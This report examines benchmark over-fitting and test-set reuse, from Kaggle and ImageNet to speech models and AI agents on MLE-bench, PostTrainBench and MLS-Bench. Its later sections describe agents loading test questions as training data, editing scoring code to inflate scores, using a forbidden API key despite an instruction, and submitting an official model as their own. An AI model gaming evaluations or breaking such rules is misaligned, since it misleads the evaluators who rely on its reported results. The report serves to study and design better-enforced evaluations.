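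A study of Kaggle contests concludes that over-fitting through test-set reuse is a smaller danger than textbooks suggest, and that differences between datasets may matter more. It also questions whether limits on reusing test data make results more reliable. The evidence for that is weaker, because every contest in the study already had limits. Entrants knew that a private score would decide the prizes, and as Blum and Hardt describe, Kaggle restricts how often people can resubmit and, to some extent, the precision of the scores it shows. The study shows that over-fitting is small under these rules, but not how large it would be without them.

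Roelofs and colleagues avoided studying changes in rank because, when hundreds of entries have nearly the same score, tiny random differences can move an entry many places. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a newer study of the site's records, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

### Why the rankings survived

Recht and colleagues discuss two explanations for the lack of over-fitting. One is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that researchers already behave as though they were using the Ladder. The other is that the usual way of training produces a narrow range of networks. Researchers try thousands of configurations, but nearly all the networks worth scoring learned from the same training images with similar optimizers, so few can do well on the test set and badly elsewhere. The convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10,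 which fits the second explanation and would also reduce selection inflation. Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little reason to prefer either explanation.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the Ladder and the Kaggle study, argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures don't, even when the datasets are similar, so Hardt considers rankings the main scientific product of a benchmark. One of Hardt's examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is a harder test than Recht and colleagues' re-scoring of finished networks, because it checks whether the designs themselves are better.

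ImageNot still gave every design the same training data. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI systems with exams made for people, cites evidence that rankings are stable only under that condition. Hardt worries that rankings may therefore be unstable for large language models, which learn from huge web collections that outsiders can't inspect. A worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same task data before testing.

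Language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding other models can change the order. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Now add two models that rank below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1, so B now leads although neither model has changed.

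By October 2026, Hardt considered AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The stable rankings of the ImageNet years are therefore good evidence about contests where everyone trains on the same data for one task, but weak evidence about comparisons of language models.

### Speech models that recognise the test

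When a test set is split at random, the public and private parts share its quirks, so an entry that learned them does well on both and the split doesn't expose the problem. Researchers at Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI, found this kind of fitting in speech recognition.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues tested 11 widely used open models for automatic speech recognition (ASR) on two public benchmarks, VoxPopuli (speeches in the European Parliament) and LibriSpeech (audiobooks). Developers compare models by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the official transcript. The study grew out of preliminary tests in Hume's own benchmark, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026).

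They looked for cases where a model that only listened would have no reason to match the official transcript:

- **Mistakes in the transcript.** Four models that are good at matching sounds flagged 1,113 places where they all disagreed with VoxPopuli's transcript. Human annotators had marked 93% of the flagged places they checked. In one clip, the speaker mentions "one thousand six hundred" amendments, but the transcript has "1".
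- **Silenced numbers.** They erased a number from the audio and checked whether the model wrote it anyway.
- **Spellings that sound the same.** VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech always has "Mister". Some LibriSpeech transcripts have "any one" and others "anyone".

The controls included Parliament speeches from June 2026 and audiobook recordings by 14 new readers, both too recent for any of the models to have trained on. They also included 450 private clips of conversation and artificial voices made to read the benchmark sentences aloud.

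The six models with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes in the transcripts. Every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or fewer. The mistakes affect about 3% of the words, so reproducing 30% of them instead of 10% would lower a model's error rate by about 0.6 points. That could account for much, though probably not all, of the gap between the two groups.

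On LibriSpeech, the strongest models filled in silenced numbers 30% to 40% of the time, and several did so less often on the new recordings. Six of the 11 models matched the "Mr" or "Mister" convention significantly more often than random switching would, and eight did so for "any one" and "anyone".

Many Parliament speeches open with "Thank you, Mr President", but VoxPopuli's transcripts systematically omit the thanks. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a joint post by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird with Hugging Face, which runs a public speech leaderboard, reports that six of 11 models left out the thanks in one original clip. Five did when an artificial copy of the same speaker's voice read the sentence, one did with a copy of a voice from the 2026 speeches, and none did with a generic voice. The models could transcribe the words, but some dropped the thanks when the recording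 sounded like the benchmark.

Lebryk and colleagues also found that adding ordinary conversation to the end of a real VoxPopuli clip made five of the six models mostly stop copying the mistakes, while adding another VoxPopuli clip didn't. In three models, removing a single pattern of internal activity cut the copying by 82% to 92%.

Nobody knows how the models came to copy mistakes. Possible causes include developers choosing between versions by their benchmark scores, leaked test data and memorised examples. About 40% of the speakers in VoxPopuli's test set also appear in the training data that Hugging Face distributes, but the models copied mistakes no more often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Most of the models that frequently copied mistakes had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3, which rarely did, had trained on 40 million.

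Lebryk and colleagues advise benchmark designers against purely random splits. Separating test data by date or by speaker would show whether a model does well on new recordings, and a private test set would be better still. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* reports that the leaderboard now includes private recordings, but that its default average still uses only the public sets. ("Benchmaxxing" is slang for optimising a model for its benchmark.) The leaderboard also has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that shows how often each model reproduces transcript mistakes and matches each dataset's spelling.

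### What a judge can conclude

Each of the three invented results below uses 10,000 visible and 10,000 new items, and the two methods differ on 10% of items. The standard error is 0.32 points for each lead and about 0.45 points for the change in the lead from visible to new items.

| Pattern | Visible scores, new method and baseline | Re-run scores, new method and baseline | Lead, before and after |
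|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall equally | 84.0, 82.0 | 79.1, 77.0 | 2.0, 2.1 |
| One falls alone | 84.0, 82.0 | 82.2, 82.0 | 2.0, 0.2 |
| The order changes within noise | 82.3, 82.0 | 81.8, 82.0 | 0.3, −0.2 |

If both methods' scores fall equally, the new data are probably harder, as on the rebuilt ImageNet set, and the new method's lead holds on both the visible and the new data. The judge can't rule out that both visible scores were inflated by the same amount, but that wouldn't change which method won. Neither 84% nor 79% is a reliable estimate of accuracy on other data.

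Only the new method's score fell on the re-run. Its lead shrank by 1.8 points, or four standard errors, so its inventor can't claim a 2-point gain on the new data. If the organiser split one pool at random, selection on the visible items is the likely cause. If the organiser collected the new items separately, the method may instead be sensitive to some change in the data, and the organiser would need a random split of the old pool to distinguish the two causes. A lucky seed wouldn't cause this pattern if the organiser only re-scored the same network.

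A fall in rank is weak evidence of over-tuning, because the visible leader usually got there partly by luck and tends to fall even if its team did nothing wrong. In a contest with 20 honest entries, about one score will change by at least two standard errors by chance. Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, which asked entrants to find signs of the particle in physics data, gave clearer evidence. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the leader on the public scores finished eighth on the private ones. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from the private results.

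If the visible score and the re-run rank two entries in different orders, and neither lead is as large as its standard error, the judge should call it a tie or test on more items. Organisers can check for ties by drawing many random samples from the test items, with replacement, and ranking the entries on each. In the Higgs contest, this showed that the winner was secure, and that second and third could have swapped places but were both clearly ahead of fourth.

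On *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search engines, the top public entry ranked third or fourth on average when the organisers used private queries with the same kind of labels. This drop is poor evidence of over-fitting, because there were only 45 private queries against 5,793 public ones, which makes a private score about 11 times as noisy.

Errors in the test itself can also be larger than the gaps between entries. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found this among neighbouring systems in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. Correcting the errors changed the order of neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did. Many published comparisons don't check for ties. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring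 what matters*, only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

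## Applying the rules to AI agents that tune models themselves

An AI agent can now do the whole job of a competition entrant. A language model writes training code, a surrounding program (the *scaffold*) runs it, and the model reads the result, edits the code and tries again until time runs out.

The same statistics apply to agents, but an agent can base far more choices on the scores it sees than a person can. A person limited to three submissions a day would need more than five months to make 500. AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, can try 500 versions of a solution in a day. Most versions build on the scores of earlier ones, which makes the search adaptive. If test scores reach the agent during this search, they work like training labels. In the coin-flip example, 500 scored answer sheets were enough to reach 71% on 1,000 questions that could only be guessed.

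### MLE-bench's rules

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. In the experiments, the agent had up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. The main measure is the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have won at least a bronze medal, which means finishing in the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more teams. The OpenAI researchers compared agents with Kaggle's private leaderboards because some competitors had over-fitted to the public ones.

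The agent has to train a model that makes the predictions. It may not write them from its own knowledge or look up solutions online. A language model checks the logs for violations. A plagiarism checker compares the agent's code with 50 public notebooks from the same competition, and similarity above 60% disqualifies the attempt.

Kaggle entrants can often get a public score up to five times a day. MLE-bench agents can use a server to check whether their file is valid as often as they like, but they never get a score. They have to choose between solutions using their own validation data, and they can choose wrongly. When GPT-4o ran in AIDE for 100 hours, its medal count sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

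### What extra attempts are worth

Chan and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent gets several attempts and the best one counts. If c of n runs won a medal in a competition, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them did so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. If one run in 16 won a medal, allowing eight attempts raises the chance from 6% to 50%.

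The average chance of OpenAI's o1-preview model winning a medal in a competition rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If the chance had been 16.9% in every competition, eight attempts would have raised it to 77%. The real gain was smaller because the model won most of its medals in the same competitions each time. But an entrant who ran an agent eight times and published only the best result for each competition could still double the agent's reported medal rate without improving the agent.

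GPT-4o gained less from extra time than from extra attempts. Its rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24, and to 17.0% with the best of six 24-hour attempts.

### Test scores inside the search

OpenAI publishes the grading program and the code that prepares the test answers, so entrants run MLE-bench on their own machines, where they can access the answers. In early 2026, a commenter on GitHub read the public code and papers behind the leaderboard and reported that several agents had used the grader during their search.

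The strongest use is as a *fitness function*, the number that an evolutionary search tries to raise. (Such a search keeps a population of programs, modifies the promising ones and scores the results.) According to the commenter, the public code for FM-Agent, also called Famou-Agent, gave each candidate program

fitness = sigmoid(test score) + medal bonus.

The sigmoid maps any score into the range from 0 to 1, and the bonus is 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold, so any program with a medal ranks above any program without one. For example, a program that scores 0.80 without a medal gets 0.69, while one that scores 0.82 and wins bronze gets 1.69.

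The Famou-Agent team replied that its agent used feedback only from a separate validation set. The public code may not show whether this is true. A rival entrant, BenMyoung, pointed out in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the leading Famou entry linked to an earlier version of the agent than the one the team submitted.

LoongFlow, another evolutionary agent, used the test score to choose which candidate program to develop next, with higher-scoring programs more likely to be chosen. In practice this made the test score close to a fitness function, and the critics treated it as one. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) published the full framework along with the results. A critic in the thread noted that the team had already acknowledged elsewhere that it used the test score this way.

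The weakest use of the grader is as a signal to stop. The paper on KAPSO, an agent from the company Leeroo, discloses that a run ends early once the grader reports a medal. This reveals very little about the answers, because the grader reports "no medal" for every submission until the last. A run of up to 500 submissions therefore has only about 500 possible histories of feedback, which carry at most about 9 bits of information.

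MLE-bench counts medals. Suppose an agent produces 20 equally good candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of reaching bronze. It wins a medal 5% of the time if it picks one without seeing the grader's verdict, but 64% of the time if it can check each candidate and stop at the first medal. The gain would be smaller in practice because real candidates share many of their errors, but learning only whether a candidate earned a medal can still inflate the result a lot.

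### The argument over the leaderboard

In the LoongFlow thread, the user AtrixTang argued that a search guided by test scores amounts to training on the test set, because the search gains more information about the answers with each extra hour. Kaggle entrants risk choosing a solution that over-fits their validation data, a risk LoongFlow did not face. AtrixTang wanted a separate leaderboard for entries that used test scores this way. Another user, JunnHuo, was more concerned that nobody could check the entries without public code, and asked for columns showing how each agent was evaluated.

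The maintainer joe-needham replied that entrants did not have to publish their code or full methods, and accepted the entry on 20 February 2026. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page then marked LoongFlow and another agent, Disarray, under "Known Leakage". This marking applied only when an agent's own developers reported using leaked test labels. The maintainers later moved both entries to a separate table.

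This penalised the teams that disclosed what they had done. KAPSO and the Famou entries stayed on the main leaderboard. The GitHub commenter found complete code for only 15 of the 28 main entries, and argued for returning to a single table with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback. One reason was that entries already differed in hardware, from one older V100 processor to two H100s, and in running time, from 12 to 36 hours.

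The commenter is right that nobody has measured how much the feedback helped. LoongFlow won medals in 62.7% of competitions, while MLEvolve, which used no test feedback according to its code, won them in 61.3% in half the time. The two used different language models and hardware, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A faster processor can help an agent find a solution that really is better, but selection on test scores also rewards luck that won't carry over to new data. A column is therefore enough for hardware, while AtrixTang's separate table is better for test feedback, provided the organisers can find out who used it.

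### Two entries that outsiders couldn't check

BenMyoung's team at the company Dalpha entered Cobra Agent, which would have taken first place. Other users found that its validity check ran the full grader, which also returns the score and medal thresholds, instead of using the official server. BenMyoung replied that the check discarded this extra output, so the agent saw only "valid" or "invalid", and that the agent chose its submission by cross-validation. The agent called the check from under five to over 20 times per run.

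That may well be true, but the function that ran the grader is private. The team published some of the agent's code but declined to share its logs. The entry was still open in late April, and BenMyoung was waiting for new submission criteria.

OpenAI paused MLE-bench submissions on 24 April 2026. In May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reported medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in the benchmark's smaller "Lite" set, from a single run. It included a signed-off statement that the scaffold gave the agent no signals from the test set.

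The entry also has a problem with a rule that the statement doesn't cover. Its list of 22 competitions leaves out one on New York taxi fares, where the agent got no medal (warlockee blames a fault in the grader), and includes Spaceship Titanic, where it won gold. OpenAI's list has the taxi competition and not Spaceship Titanic. On that list, the same results give 19 medals out of 22, or 86% instead of 91%. Outsiders can confirm this by comparing the two lists, though they can't check the statement about test signals.

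Even an honest agent can exploit faults in the test. In a Lite competition about requests for free pizza, one column of the data reveals the outcome. OpenAI postponed fixing this and similar leaks until a second version, because changing the tasks would invalidate existing results.

### PostTrainBench shows agents the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent test feedback, which MLE-bench forbids. It studies *post-training*, the stage that turns a language model trained on raw text (a *base model*) into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, the name of one benchmark, and ten hours on one H100 processor to raise the model's score on that benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks.

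The agent has unrestricted internet access and a script that scores its model on the target benchmark, which it can run as often as time allows. The final score comes from the same benchmark. The agent may not train on the test data, edit the script, or start from a model other than the assigned base model. A second AI agent then checks the code for violations, and a flagged run gets the base model's score. The second agent's instructions explicitly allow agents to look at the test questions and use them for evaluation.

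In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. After the first successful training run, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems. The agent trained again, reached 37.3% and submitted that model, which was a sensible choice but also test-set selection.

The best agent in the paper averaged 23.2%, against 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Selection can't explain most of a gain that large, but it matters when scores are close. In one case Rank and colleagues highlight, an agent's model scored 33% on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, and the official model 31%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the agent had chosen among ten equally good checkpoints whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, selection alone would have added about 2.4 points.

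In another highlighted case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, against 67% for the official version. That gap is too big to be luck, but the same agent trained on BFCL's evaluation data with three of the four base models, apparently misled by a dataset that labels those questions "train". The 89% presumably comes from a run that the checker cleared, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can make mistakes.

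### Does PostTrainBench reward fitting one test?

Bespoke Labs, which built the rival benchmark AutoResearchExam, argues that standard tests of automated research may not distinguish real progress from over-fitting to validation scores. PostTrainBench is open to this criticism because it has no hidden evaluation. Rank and colleagues list as a limitation of their benchmark that agents optimise for single tasks and don't produce general models.

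Epoch AI argues on its *PostTrainBench* page that the final score reflects broad skill at post-training, not performance on any one task, because it averages over four models and seven benchmarks. This is a good argument about the agent, since one that can raise scores on arithmetic, programming and health advice must know something general about training. But averaging doesn't remove the inflation that selection adds to the scores themselves.

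Agents also broke the rules in the prompt. The checker flagged contamination 23 times across five agents, including 12 times in 84 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent. Some agents loaded the test questions as training data. Opus 4.6 looked up the numbers of the BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but an agent that can see the test questions and its own errors can hardly avoid some version of it.

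Developers add a second loop of tuning around the agent's own. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems designed to do better on PostTrainBench, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) adds one more, tested against agents with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each team can revise its system after seeing the same seven benchmarks.

A simple fix would be to split each benchmark's questions into public and private parts, as Kaggle does, and add a second, unannounced test of the same skill. A model that had really learned arithmetic, for example, would do well on both the private questions and the unannounced test.

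### MLS-Bench's frozen harness

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) requires agents to develop new methods instead of raising scores on one dataset. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent may edit one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function. Everything else is frozen, including the evaluation code and shared settings such as the number of epochs. The agent can still change settings that define a method, such as an optimizer's learning-rate schedule.

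Lyu and colleagues include at least three human-designed baselines in every task, and reject a task if the baselines don't reproduce their published performance inside the editable region. They also cap the size of the submitted model, because a bigger network can beat a better method. Without the cap, some agents beat the best human method by using larger models, though average scores didn't consistently rise.

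A method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. On each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The task score is the geometric mean over settings, which falls more than an ordinary average when a method fails in one of them. Scores of 60, 60 and 10 have an ordinary average of 43 but a geometric mean of 33.

In the main experiment, an agent had 20 actions, at most three of which could be test runs, and submitted one of the versions it had tested. The table gives the average over the 12 areas.

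| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human baseline | | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The human figure is below 50 because different baselines win on different metrics. All five agents improved by 7 to 8 points after the first test. Selection could explain part of that gain, since each agent chose among results it had seen, but with three tests it had few results to choose from.

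Lyu and colleagues conclude that tuning is easier for agents than inventing methods. They compared a prompt that asked for scientific innovation with one that asked for engineering improvements, and three of the five models scored higher with the engineering prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with both, so the finding applies mainly to the weaker models. Experts who read the submissions found that most of them recombined parts of the supplied baselines, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to present a hyperparameter search as a new method. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between agents' methods and human ones may have narrowed.

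The most relevant result for organisers comes from a smaller experiment in which Lyu and colleagues gave the search access to only two of the three settings. They tried an evolutionary search and a method that keeps training the model on feedback from its experiments. Scores on the two available settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. The second method was trained on only two tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but this pattern is to be expected from a long search that optimises only for the available settings.

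### Rules that need isolation

Some rules apply to agents unchanged. Entrants should get equal time and hardware, declare how many attempts they made, and average over several runs. OpenAI recommends at least three runs. The organiser should freeze the submission before scoring it on unseen data. If the claim is that the agent is good at building models, the organiser should freeze the agent itself and run it again on new tasks.

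Other rules are only instructions in the prompt, and agents don't reliably follow those. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use the supplied OpenAI key to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs, it used the key for that anyway, probably because the instruction was no longer in its working memory. A more strongly worded instruction could be lost the same way.

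| Rule | What happened when it relied on instructions | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No test scores during the search | Agents' developers connected the MLE-bench grader to the search | Keep the answers and grader on a separate machine that returns only "valid" or "invalid" |
| No training on test questions | PostTrainBench agents downloaded them | Score on unpublished questions |
| No changes to the scoring code | In early PostTrainBench trials, an agent edited it to inflate its scores | Score the result with a clean copy elsewhere |
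| No other use of the grading key | An agent generated training data with it | Put the grading model behind a service so that the agent never holds the key |
| No swapping in another model | An agent submitted the official version of the model it was meant to train | Compare the submitted weights with known public models |

Time limits also have to be enforced from outside the agent, as in the Orcetra case.

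Isolating an agent during a run can't remove what its language model learned beforehand. MLE-bench's test sets often come from public Kaggle data, and Chan and colleagues found that an early GPT-4 model could recite rows of one Kaggle dataset from memory. They found no sign that memorization inflated GPT-4o's results. Its score barely changed when they rewrote the task descriptions to hide where the competitions came from (8.4% against 8.5%). But they don't guarantee this for later models, and only data created after a model's training can rule out memorization.

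Running every agent in isolation also takes an organiser a lot of compute. One pass through MLE-bench takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, and MLS-Bench takes about 700 H100-hours. To use less, the organiser could let entrants run their agents on their own hardware and submit the final training programs. The organiser would then run each program once on data that didn't exist when the agents were working. An agent that had searched on the old test scores could still submit its best program, but it would lose any advantage it got from choosing programs that scored well by chance.
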